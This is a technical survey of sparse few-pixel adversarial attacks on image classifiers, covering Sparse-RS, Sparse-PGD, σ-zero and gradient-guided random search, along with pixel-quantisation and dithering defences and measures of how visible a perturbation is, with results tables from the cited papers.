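PGD₀ is projected gradient descent with the perturbation limited to k pixels. CornerSearch first tries all eight extreme colours on every pixel, which takes 401,408 queries before it combines any of them. Because of the number of queries, Croce and colleagues could run it on only 100 images.

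The JSMA variant repeatedly picks the pixel with the largest gradient and sets each channel to 0 or 1 according to the derivative's sign. It uses the same extreme colours as Sparse-RS and has the exact gradient, yet it fools VGG-16 less than half as often. The colours can't explain that gap, which more likely arises because the variant never drops a pixel once it has chosen it, while Sparse-RS revises its set thousands of times. A black-box version of the variant had only estimated gradients but tried a new set of 50 pixels every ten queries, and it reached a higher success rate on VGG-16 (49.6%) than the white-box version.

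These figures count whole pixels. When Croce and colleagues limited Sparse-RS to 50 colour values instead, it reached 92.8% on VGG-16. Fifty pixels contain 150 colour values, so the two budgets aren't comparable.

### Continuous masks and values

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, use gradients to choose both which pixels to change and how to change their colours. They write the perturbation as a set of colour changes multiplied by a mask, which is 1 for the k pixels that may change and 0 for the rest. They update the colour changes with the L∞ form of projected gradient descent, limited only by the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

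Since a mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, Zhong and Liu give every pixel a real-valued score, adjust the scores by gradient steps, and put the k highest-scoring pixels in the mask. Suppose k is 2 and four pixels score 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5. If a step raises the third score to 1.0, the third pixel replaces the second in the mask, so a small change in score returns one pixel to its original colour and changes the colour of another. If the mask stays the same for three rounds and the attack hasn't succeeded, the program draws new scores at random.

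One version of the attack updates the colours of only the pixels currently in the mask. The other also updates the colours of pixels outside the mask, so that they already have useful values if they enter it later. Neither version checks whether a step has improved the loss before moving on to the next image.

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, have no fixed k and try to change as few colour values as possible. They replace the L0 count with a smooth formula that adds up, over all colour values,

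(change)² / ((change)² + σ)

with σ = 0.001. On the 0–1 scale, a change of 0.5 contributes 0.996 to the total, a change of 0.03 contributes 0.47, and a change of one grid step contributes 0.015. The total is close to a true count when the changes are either large or very small.

Minimising this formula tends to leave many tiny nonzero changes, so after each step σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, or 76.5 grid steps. It rises to remove more changes while the image fools the classifier, and falls when the image doesn't. σ-zero keeps the successful image with the fewest changed values. Cinà and colleagues report that, across 18 models, σ-zero beat 11 other sparse attacks in success rate, number of changes and speed.

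*GreedyPixel* goes through pixels one at a time, in an order based on a surrogate network, and tests candidate values by querying the target. It keeps only changes that lower the loss. It computes the order once, at the start, whereas the original saliency attack recomputes its map after every change.

### How far a gradient can mispredict one pixel

The preprint *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) treats all these attacks as local searches, each with a rule for proposing a new set of pixels and values and a rule for accepting it. The preprint's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to guide its proposals and, like Sparse-RS, accepts only improvements.

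The argument for this combination starts with a bound on the gradient's error. Write g for the derivatives of the margin with respect to one pixel's C channels, and v for the change to that pixel. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by g·v, the sum of each derivative times its channel's change. The real change differs from this prediction because the derivatives themselves shift as the colour moves. Let λ be the fastest rate at which they can shift. Then:

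- After a fraction t of the move, the derivatives have shifted by at most λt‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v.
- Adding up the resulting error over the whole move gives at most λ‖v‖²/2.
- No channel can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

The prediction is therefore wrong by at most λC/2, or 1.5λ for a colour pixel. If λ is 0.4, the error can reach 0.6, so a predicted fall of 0.9 means a real fall of at least 0.3, but a predicted fall of 0.5 could be a rise of 0.1.

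Predictions can be much less accurate for large changes. Moving a channel by 255 grid steps instead of one multiplies the predicted effect by 255 but multiplies the bound on the error by 65,025. Ranking pixels is harder still, because both predictions can be wrong. With λ = 0.4, the order of two colour pixels is certain only if their predicted falls differ by more than 1.2.

The preprint doesn't estimate λ for any network, and common networks are only piecewise smooth, so the bound shows why gradients fail but not how often. To measure this, the preprint compares predicted and actual changes at intermediate images from the search. The next table gives results for the 0.1% of unused pixels with the largest predicted falls, each changed to the colour selected using the gradient. All four networks were adversarially trained.

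| Network | Predicted change in margin | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gowal | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag | −0.564 | −0.110 |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-18 | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50 | −0.079 | +0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, the pixels ranked highest by the gradient improved the attack on average, by about a fifth of the gain estimated from the gradient. On the ImageNet networks, they made the attack slightly worse.

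### Why the sign still sets the value

GRS nevertheless uses the gradient to choose each new pixel's colour. By the linear argument behind the corner attacks, that colour is extreme, with each channel set to 1 if its derivative is negative and 0 if it is positive. For a stored colour of (200, 30, 120) and derivatives of (−0.5, 0.2, −0.1) on the 0–1 scale, the recommended colour is (255, 0, 255), and the predicted fall in the margin is 0.108 + 0.024 + 0.053, or about 0.18. The bound guarantees an actual fall only if λ is below about 0.12.

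Choosing an extreme colour requires less information from the gradient than choosing a pixel, because it needs only three signs at one pixel rather than a comparison of uncertain predictions for 1,024 pixels. The preprint also proves that the recommended colour beats a random extreme colour, on average, by at least half the sum of the absolute derivatives minus λC. For a colour pixel, this guarantees an average advantage when the absolute derivatives add up to more than 6λ.

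The colour recommended by the gradient was the best of the eight extremes in 26–36% of cases on nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained networks, and in 15–23% of cases on ImageNet models. A random choice would be the best in 12.5% of cases. On the CIFAR-10 models, the search accepted new pixels 1.3 to 3.0 times as often with the recommended colour as with a random one.

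These percentages compare extreme colours only with one another, and say nothing about whether some colour in between would have been better than all eight. An ablation comes closer to that question. An earlier version of GRS spent a quarter of its steps moving the values of all the chosen pixels along the gradient's sign, by 0.25 at a time. Dropping those steps made no significant difference on any of five CIFAR-10 settings:

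| CIFAR-10 model | k | With value steps | Without value steps | Random extreme colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 5.8% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| Gowal | 20 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Sehwag, L∞ training | 20 | 5.3% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Sehwag, L2 training | 20 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| sTRADES | 20 | 58.0% | 58.4% | 60.3% |

The figures are robust accuracy, the share of all images that the network still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. In the last column, the attack keeps the value steps but starts each new pixel at a randomly chosen extreme value.

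The value steps took time away from swapping pixels, so the test shows only that refining values helped no more than the extra swaps would have. It is still the closest test in this literature to those missing from Carlini and Wagner's comparison with JSMA, and the benefit of continuous values was too small to detect.

Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) trained networks on single-step sparse attacks, and stronger attacks then fooled those networks on every image. To test whether the single-step attack had merely made changes of the wrong size, they scaled its perturbations down by various factors. For a network trained with k = 20, accuracy on the scaled perturbations never fell below 69.1%. They concluded that the attack had picked poor pixels. Scaling every change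 by the same factor tests only a few of the possible values, but the stronger attacks also chose very different pixels, which supports their conclusion.

### One step of gradient-guided random search

GRS starts from k random pixels with random values, and then repeats the following:

1. Compute the predicted benefit of adding each unused pixel at its recommended extreme colour, and the predicted loss from restoring each pixel already changed.
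2. Draw pixels to add at random, with a mild preference for high predicted benefit.
3. Draw the same number of pixels to restore, with a stronger preference for those that seem to contribute least.
4. Run the network on the new image, and keep it only if the margin has fallen.
5. If the margin hasn't fallen, exclude all the pixels just proposed until some later proposal succeeds.

The strength of each preference depends on a temperature. An unused pixel whose score is one standard deviation above average is e^(1/4), or 1.28, times as likely to be drawn as an average pixel. For restoring pixels, the corresponding factor is e, about 2.7. The preference is stronger for restoring because the gradient ranked changed pixels much more accurately than unused ones. On four adversarially trained ImageNet models, its ranking of changed pixels had a correlation of 0.63–0.65 with their real contributions,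 compared with 0.06–0.12 for unused pixels.

Without the exclusion in step 5, the search would keep proposing the same few highly ranked pixels, because the gradient doesn't change until the image does.

The acceptance rule in step 4 matters most. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates why with a simplified model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful and an attack with k = 20 needs ten of them at once. When the gradients carry no information, the attack succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps if it accepts every proposal, but needs about 300 steps if it accepts only improvements.

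Real networks showed the same pattern. When GRS accepted every proposal, the share of images still labelled correctly rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 9.1 to 24.0 on ImageNet. This version was weaker than Sparse-PGD on all ten models where both figures are available, even though both methods accept every change. On Gowal's network, for instance, it left 26.1% of images correctly labelled, compared with 9.4% for the better version of Sparse-PGD. Extreme values may therefore suit a search that can reject bad jumps but handicap one that can't. However, Sparse-PGD also accumulates information in its pixel scores from one step to the next, which could explain some of the difference.

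### The order reverses between models

Zhong and Liu combined the two kinds of attack in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs both versions of Sparse-PGD and then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 iterations each, and succeeds on an image if any of them fools the classifier. Later attacks run only on images where the earlier ones failed.

The next table gives robust accuracy for eight of the preprint's settings. The Sparse-PGD column shows the better of its two versions. The sAT and sTRADES networks were adversarially trained against Sparse-PGD, and XCiT is a transformer with ordinary L∞ adversarial training.

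| Model | k | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | σ-zero | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Gowal | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 23.3% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Sehwag, L2 training | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 26.9% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% | 78.4% | 73.5% |
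| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 85.8% | 83.3% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.7% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-50 | 50 | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 34.1% |
| ImageNet, XCiT | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 37.2% | 58.6% |

On the two networks trained against sparse attacks, the two versions of Sparse-PGD left between 75% and 84% of images correctly labelled, while Sparse-RS left 35% and 61%. Zhong and Liu's tests on the full CIFAR-10 test set gave nearly the same figures, with 75–85% for their attack and 36% and 62% for Sparse-RS. These networks were trained on examples that Sparse-PGD produced, so some resistance to it is expected. The training also seems to have made the gradient misleading. The pixels ranked highest by the gradient tended to help the attack less than the others, and the colours chosen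 from it were no better than chance.

On XCiT the gradient was informative, and Sparse-PGD did better than Sparse-RS, by 30.5% to 40.3%. However, Sparse-PGD used about three times as much computation, because a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes and Sparse-RS needs no backward passes.

Which of the two attacks is stronger also depends on the number of pixels, k. Sparse-RS was stronger on four of the five ImageNet models with k = 20, but Sparse-PGD was stronger on all five with k = 100. This may be because 10,000 random proposals are enough to improve a set of 20 pixels but too few for a set of 100.

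These reversals show that neither extreme nor continuous values are always better. Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD differ in how they choose pixels, how they choose values and which changes they accept, and the acceptance rule mattered most in the ablations.

The low scores of σ-zero and GreedyPixel are partly due to the test's design. σ-zero minimises the number of colour values it changes, so it gains nothing from putting those changes in the same pixel, but the test counted pixels. It did much better on ImageNet, where it was statistically level with GRS on two of the five models. The test let GreedyPixel change only the first k pixels in its order, so its result depends heavily on a ranking computed before the attack began.

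### Results and costs of the new attack

The preprint's main comparison covers 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet with k = 50. GRS was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble on eight, not significantly different from it on nine, and significantly weaker on one, Sehwag's L2-trained network. About one significant result in 18 comparisons would be expected by chance. Across all the CIFAR-10 tests, GRS fooled the networks on 455 images where the ensemble failed, and the ensemble fooled them on 263 where GRS failed.

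Each attack therefore finds adversarial examples that the other misses. On XCiT, robust accuracy was 26.4% under GRS alone and 23.4% when an image counted as fooled if either attack succeeded. Running both still gives the most reliable estimate of a network's robustness.

GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes on an image when it fails to fool the classifier, while the full ensemble uses 70,000. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 for the ensemble's three attacks. The ensemble's times assume that all three attacks run on every image. In normal use, the ensemble skips images on which an attack has already succeeded, so the gap would be smaller.

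The result on sTRADES remains unexplained. None of the gradient measurements favoured GRS there, yet it lowered accuracy 3.4 percentage points further than Sparse-RS did, and removing the gradient from the choice of either pixels or colours weakened the earlier version.

The experiments used separate images for tuning and testing, and repeated runs on ImageNet varied by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. But the evidence for GRS comes from the preprint that introduced it, which includes a promise to release code and results for every image. Zhong and Liu's figures independently support the comparison between the older attacks, but not GRS's lead. Another limitation is that the RobustBench models date from 2020 to 2024.

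### Success before rounding

Sparse-RS needs no rounding because it uses only extreme values. The continuous attacks need rounding, but their algorithms omit it. Sparse-PGD checks for success on a real-valued array immediately after updating it. σ-zero clips values to the range from 0 to 1 and removes small changes, but it doesn't round what is left. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* rechecks that every attack's successes are misclassified, differ from the original in at most k pixels, and have all values between 0 and 1. An array with unrounded values can pass that check, so the success rates above are not true success rates.

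GRS can also end with values off the grid, because it starts with random values. With k = 20, its first accepted proposal replaces 16 of the 20 starting pixels, and later ones replace most of the rest, so fractional values should remain mainly in images that GRS fools almost at once. Starting from random extreme colours, as Sparse-RS does, would avoid this.

Rounding should harm few-pixel attacks less than attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. It cannot push an attack over its pixel budget, because unchanged pixels already have whole-number values, and it cannot erase a change of 100 steps. If an attack changes 20 colour pixels by about 100 steps in every channel, the perturbation is about 775 steps long. By the earlier estimate for a linear score, rounding typically shifts the score by about 0.04% of the attack's gain.

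Such a small shift from rounding matters only if the attack stops extremely close to the decision boundary. In the preprint's tests, Sparse-PGD moved values by 0.25, or 63.75 grid steps, at a time. That leaves many values between grid points, but steps this large will usually carry the image too far past the boundary for rounding to reverse the label change.

σ-zero is more exposed. Once the label is wrong, its loss gives it no reason to go further, and the formula for counting changes pulls the values back towards the original. Its steps also shrink as it runs, so its best image may lie just past the boundary. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack stops in the same way, and without a repair search it lost most of its successes to rounding, even on MNIST, where its changes were large. σ-zero's true success rate could therefore be well below its reported one.

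Rounding is unlikely to overturn the main comparisons. On sAT and sTRADES, Sparse-RS accounts for nearly all of the ensemble's successes, and rounding cannot affect its results. On XCiT, rounding Sparse-PGD's perturbations would have to restore the correct label on about 98 of the 1,000 test images to reverse the order. Rounding could more easily change small differences, such as the 0.4 percentage points between σ-zero and GRS on Salman's ResNet-50.

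Some work on sparse attacks does account for the integer values that pixels must take. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) define the problem with integer pixel values from 0 to 255, ignore that constraint during optimisation, and round at the end. They report a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their attack also penalises the largest changes, so rounding is a harder test for it than for attacks that can use the full range. The other continuous attacks could be checked similarly by rounding each successful image and running the network on it again.

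## Classifiers that reduce the number of pixel levels

The rounding described so far happens when an attacker saves an image with 256 levels for each pixel value. A defender can also have the classifier round its input to fewer levels, such as 16 or 2, before passing it to the network. The defender hopes this will erase small perturbations that survived being saved.

### The smallest change that survives

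*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reduces each pixel value to i bits by multiplying it, on the 0–1 scale, by 2ⁱ − 1, rounding to the nearest whole number, and dividing by 2ⁱ − 1. With 4 bits the multiplier is 15, which gives 16 levels. On the 0–255 scale these are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255, so a value of 100 becomes 102.

A pixel value that starts on a level has to move at least halfway to the next level to have any effect. The table gives the distances in stored grid steps.

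| Bits | Levels | Distance between levels | Half that distance | Smallest whole-number change from 0 that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 255 | 127.5 | 128 |

When a classifier rounds pixel values to one bit, an attack can raise a black pixel by 127 steps, almost half the range, and rounding still returns it to 0. Rounding leaves a change from black (0) to white (255) intact at every bit depth, because every depth includes both levels.

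Values near a rounding threshold are an exception. An original image always lies on the 256-level grid, but its values can fall anywhere between the levels of a coarser grid. With 4 bits, 93 rounds down to 85 and 94 rounds up to 102, so a change of 1 becomes a change of 17.

More thresholds expose more values to attack. With a budget of 2 steps, an attacker can push four of the 256 possible values across each threshold. If an image's values were spread evenly, rounding to 16 levels would expose 23% of them (60 of the 256 possible values), and rounding to 2 levels would expose 1.6%. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the attacker could change about 720 values by 17 steps each after rounding to 16 levels, or about 48 values by 255 steps each after rounding to 2 levels. One-bit rounding therefore turns a faint perturbation into something like a few-pixel attack with extreme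 values, but only values that were already close to mid-grey can be changed.

Xu and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which an attacker sets every pixel value to either 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks uniformly grey to a person, but one-bit rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. For this reason, Xu and colleagues didn't propose rounding as a defence by itself.

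### Results against attacks that ignored the rounding

In their main tests, the attacker knew the network but not that the classifier would round its input. Each attack started from 100 correctly labelled images and produced valid 8-bit images before the extra rounding. The table shows accuracy under attack without and with that rounding. The Carlini–Wagner attacks and JSMA aimed for the class after the correct one in the list of labels.

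| Attack | Distance | MNIST, 1 bit | CIFAR-10, 4 bits | ImageNet, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | L∞ | 54% → 92% | 15% → 21% | 1% → 5% |
| Basic iterative | L∞ | 9% → 87% | 8% → 29% | 0% → 4% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | L∞ | 0% → 100% | 0% → 69% | 0% → 66% |
| DeepFool | L2 | – | 2% → 72% | 11% → 44% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | L2 | 0% → 83% | 0% → 84% | 10% → 84% |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | L0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 7% | 0% → 38% |
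| JSMA | L0 | 27% → 50% | 0% → 23% | – |
| No attack | – | 99.4% → 99.3% | 94.8% → 93.1% | 69.7% → 68.0% |

On MNIST, one-bit rounding worked even against changes of 0.30, because a change that size cannot move a value below 0.20 or above 0.80 across the cutoff. It did nothing against the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, whose changes were close to the full range. Rounding also leaves JSMA's white pixels unchanged, so where it restored the correct label, it probably did so by altering the rest of the digit. The network's average confidence in JSMA's images was only about 75%, which would make their labels easier to change back.

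Rounding's weak results against the two sign methods on colour images are harder to explain. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make larger perturbations than the others. That fits the fast gradient sign method, but on CIFAR-10 the iterative method made smaller perturbations than the Carlini–Wagner L∞ attack by both L2 and L∞ distance, and rounding still restored far fewer labels. One possible reason is that the sign methods push an image away from its correct label, while the targeted attacks only need one other class to score highest.

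To deal with few-pixel attacks, they added median smoothing, which replaces each pixel value with the median of a small window around it. If eight values in a 3 by 3 window lie between 10 and 20 and an attack has set the ninth to 255, the median still lies between 10 and 20. On CIFAR-10, a 2 by 2 window raised accuracy from 0% to 88% against the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack and from 0% to 84% against JSMA. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.8% to 89.3%, a much larger drop than 4-bit rounding caused.

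The full system detects adversarial images by running the network on the original input and on each rounded or smoothed copy, then rejecting the input if the class probabilities differ too much. It caught 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, and wrongly rejected 4% to 8% of ordinary images.

Xu and colleagues also tried an attack that other researchers had built to evade the detector. On MNIST it succeeded on 68% of images when the size of the perturbation was unlimited, but on only 1% when it was limited to 0.3. However, gradients could not pass through the rounding step, so the attack restarted from random points until an attempt succeeded, and later attacks used a better method.

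### Attacks that account for the rounding

Rounding blocks gradients because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this problem by using the real rounding step to calculate the network's output and replacing it with a smooth function to calculate derivatives. The simplest smooth function treats the rounded value as equal to the original.

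Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, used a more refined substitute, an average of the levels that gives nearer levels more weight. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, two-level rounding still raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.4% for an ordinary network and from 92.7% to 97.3% for an adversarially trained one.

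The results on CIFAR-10 were poor, even with a budget of only 2 grid steps. The table shows results for an ordinary network before and after retraining on rounded images.

| Levels per channel | No attack | Under attack | Retrained, no attack | Retrained, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 95.0% | 4.2% | – | – |
| 32 | 94.4% | 4.5% | 94.8% | 6.1% |
| 16 | 92.7% | 6.7% | 94.2% | 13.8% |
| 8 | 83.7% | 9.1% | 92.3% | 28.1% |
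| 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% | 80.4% | 46.4% |

Sixteen levels equal 4 bits, the setting that restored accuracy to 84% against a Carlini–Wagner L2 attack that did not account for the rounding. The networks and attacks differ, but not enough to explain the drop to 6.7%. Retraining helps, but adversarial training without rounding reaches 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.5% under attack at four times the perturbation budget.

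Evenly spaced levels are chosen without regard to which colours occur in the images, so Chen and colleagues also tried codebooks, which are lists of colours taken from the training images. The classifier replaces each pixel with the nearest colour on the list. One of their methods for building a codebook adds the most common colour, removes every pixel whose colour is within a set distance of it, and repeats. With 300 colours, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 91.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 7.6% under attack, so choosing the levels carefully made little difference.

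### Why MNIST is the easy case

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the pixel values separate into clusters. Most MNIST values are nearly black or nearly white, so two levels represent them well and few values lie near the threshold. In the median image, an attack within the budget could move only 47 of the 784 pixels to the other level, which gives 2⁴⁷ possible rounded images. For CIFAR-10 with 300 colours, there were 300²⁷⁶ possible rounded images, or about 10⁶⁸⁴.

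CIFAR-10 colours form no such clusters, so widely spaced levels merge colours that the network needs to tell apart, while closely spaced levels let a small change move a pixel from one level to another. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with single-pixel images, dividing the pixel's range into many narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. If there are fewer levels than stripes, several stripes share a level and the classifier confuses them. Using as many levels as stripes avoids this, but a small change then moves the pixel into the wrong class.

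When only a few pixel values can change level, it is sometimes possible to check every rounded image an attacker could produce. If the network labels all of them correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. On MNIST, this check certified 96.4% of test images at a budget of 0.1. At 0.3 it certified only 4.3%, mostly because the other images had too many combinations to check.

Adding noise before rounding addresses the problem of pixel values near a threshold. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) adds random noise to each pixel and then replaces the result with the nearest cluster centre. A pixel close to one centre is nearly always assigned to it. A pixel midway between two centres may be assigned to either, with or without an attack, so the attacker can't control which. On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, accuracy under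 projected gradient descent was 94.4%, compared with 12.0% for the undefended network. The paper's guarantee and tests cover only L∞ attacks, and changing a pixel from black to white would usually overwhelm the noise.

Most other defences that only preprocess the image fared poorly once attackers took the preprocessing into account. Chen and colleagues reviewed defences including JPEG compression, image rescaling and replacing patches of the image with similar clean ones. They report that BPDA had broken most of them, and that researchers believed the rest were broken too.

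### Dithering with a few levels

In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested reducing pixel levels with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which rounds pixel values one at a time and passes each rounding error to unprocessed neighbours. Suppose three neighbouring values are all 100, the levels are 0 and 255, and the whole error goes to the next value. The first value rounds to 0 and passes on 100. The second becomes 200, which rounds to 255 and passes on −55, so the third becomes 45 and rounds to 0. Plain rounding would set all three to 0, whereas dithering roughly preserves their average brightness.

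The experiments reduced images to between 2 and 20 levels per channel before passing them to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network that was not retrained for this. The attack budget was 3 grid steps. The strongest attack, SIA, averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives preprocessing. The table shows classification accuracy when the attacker did not know about the defence.

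| Preprocessing | No attack | Projected gradient descent | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Plain rounding, 3 levels | 85.9% | 80.1% | 65.7% |
| Dithering, 2 levels | 27.5% | 29.2% | 27.8% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 91.7% | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| Dithering, 5 levels | 94.2% | 78.4% | 33.3% |
| Dithering, 20 levels | 94.9% | 7.9% | 0.7% |
| Blur only | 90.8% | 88.6% | 69.7% |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 90.8% | 89.0% | 79.6% |

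At three levels, dithering beat plain rounding on both unaltered and attacked images. But much of the protection in the last row could come from the blur, since blurring alone does almost as well against projected gradient descent. Dithering adds about 10 percentage points against SIA.

Belousov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the dithering and treated rounding as if it passed gradients through unchanged. Accuracy under SIA fell from 75.2% to 69.3% with three levels, from 55.4% to 45.9% with four, and from 79.6% to 77.3% with three levels and blur. These small drops are weak evidence of robustness. As described, the aware attack simulated the rounding but not the blur, which is differentiable and would have been easy to include. When the attack simulated three levels at every step, as the defence did, accuracy with blur rose to 89.9%. Knowing the defence shouldn't make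 an attacker weaker, so the gradient estimate was probably poor. A stronger aware attack might do much better.

### Inputs that are already binary

Rounding gives an exact guarantee when every original value is 0 or 1, because no value starts near the threshold. In *Quantum Parity Representations*, Kim, Knitter and colleagues (2026) applied the fast gradient sign method to classifiers with binary inputs. When the classifier rounded its input first, the attack did not change accuracy for ε below 0.5, but accuracy dropped sharply at 0.5. They describe this robustness as a property of the input format, not of what the model has learned.

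The data were bit strings, categorical records such as descriptions of mushrooms, and texts converted to short bit strings. None were images, so the result doesn't extend to photographs. It also doesn't protect against flipping a bit outright. The classifiers use parities, which depend on whether an even or odd number of selected bits are 1, so flipping one bit reverses every parity that includes it.

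### Which attacks a coarser grid hinders

Reducing the number of pixel levels hinders attacks that spread small changes over many pixel values, if the attacker doesn't account for the reduction. Searching over whole numbers doesn't help such an attack, because rounding to 16 levels can remove a change of 2 steps on the 256-level grid as easily as a change of 1.7. Attacks that set a few pixels to 0 or 255 lose much less of their effectiveness, and their changes don't need to be adapted to the new levels. An attacker who knows the levels can also target pixel values near the rounding thresholds, and photographs contain many of these.

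How much accuracy a classifier loses on unaltered images depends on the data. Using two levels lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point for an ordinary MNIST network but by 57 points for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Using sixteen levels lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 2 points, and dithering to three levels lowered the accuracy of the small version of DINOv2 by about 3 points. Larger networks may be less affected by coarse levels. In an image-search test, three-level dithering lowered the retrieval score by 7.3 points for the small version of DINOv2 and by 0.3 points for the largest version tested.

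## Measuring how visible a perturbation is

A pixel set to 0 or 255 keeps its value when the image is rounded to almost any number of levels, but a white dot in a dark part of a photograph can be easy to see. A change of one or two steps in every pixel is easier to undo and usually harder to see. L2 and L∞ can rank these two kinds of change in opposite orders, as the first section showed with a greyscale pixel, so they can't both be reliable measures of visibility.

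The same happens on a 299 by 299 colour photograph if one attack raises every pixel value by one level and another turns a single black pixel white, in all three channels:

- The faint change has an L∞ distance of 1 and an L2 distance of √268,203 ≈ 518.
- The white pixel has an L∞ distance of 255 and an L2 distance of √(3 × 255²) ≈ 442.

The white-pixel change is about 15% smaller than the other perturbation under L2 but 255 times larger under L∞, so the choice of distance largely determines which one counts as smaller.

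Researchers seldom justify measuring perturbations by an Lp distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks this way. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the distance matched human perception, half used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

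### Image-quality measures

Engineers who work on image compression have other measures. The simplest is the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes. Its square root is the root-mean-square (RMS) change used in earlier sections. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMS change)

The unit is the decibel, and a higher figure means a closer match. For images of a given size, all three rank perturbations exactly as L2 does. Their values don't depend on where a change falls, so a bright dot counts the same in a clear sky as in fur.

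A colour-difference measure converts each colour to a scale on which equal distances are meant to look equally different. On the common CIELAB scale, black and white are 100 apart. Neighbouring levels of mid-grey are about 0.4 apart, which is less than people can usually detect even between large flat patches. The measure applies to one pixel at a time, so whoever uses it must choose how to combine the differences across pixels. The table shows how much the result depends on that choice.

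| Measure | Every value raised by one level | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1 | 0.73 |
| RMS change | 1 | 0.85 |
| PSNR | 48.1 dB | 49.5 dB |
| Colour difference, average over pixels | about 0.4 in mid-grey areas | 0.001 |
| Colour difference, largest | about 0.4 in mid-grey areas | 100 |

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images inside small windows and averages the scores. Sen and colleagues used windows of 7 by 7 pixels. The score for a window is the product of three terms:

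- brightness: (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)
- contrast: (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)
- structure: (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean pixel values in the two windows, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, and σ₁₂ is the covariance, which is high when the two windows vary in the same way. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

If the white pixel sits in a flat black area, each window that contains it scores about 0.01 with the usual constants, so SSIM is very sensitive to the dot locally. But only 49 of the 85,849 windows contain the pixel, so the average over the whole image is still 0.9994.

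The SSIM of a faint change depends on its pattern. If every value in a flat mid-grey area rises by one level, the contrast stays the same and SSIM is 0.99997. If the values instead move up or down by one level at random, SSIM falls to about 0.98. By SSIM, the white pixel is a larger change than the uniform shift but a smaller one than the noise. In a strongly textured area, the same noise would barely affect SSIM, which matches the common experience that texture hides noise.

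### Learned perceptual distances

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations in several layers. The comparisons are weighted to fit people's judgements of which distorted image looked closer to an original. The effect of an isolated dot on the LPIPS score depends on its surroundings and on the network, so no simple formula gives it.

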